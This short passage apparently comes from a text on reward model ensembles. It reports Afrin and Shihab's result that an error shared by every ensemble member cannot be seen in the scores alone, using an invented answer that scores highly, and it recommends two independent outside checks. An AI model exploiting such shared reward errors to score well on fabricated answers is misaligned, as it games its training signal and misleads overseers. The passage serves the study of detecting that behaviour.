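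Afrin and Shihab prove that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its members share. The scores for the invented answer would be the same if its true reward were 9 and the models were nearly right. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human judgement or a search for the cited standard. They also warn that random error in a single outside measure looks exactly like an error shared by the ensemble, so they recommend two measures with independent errors.
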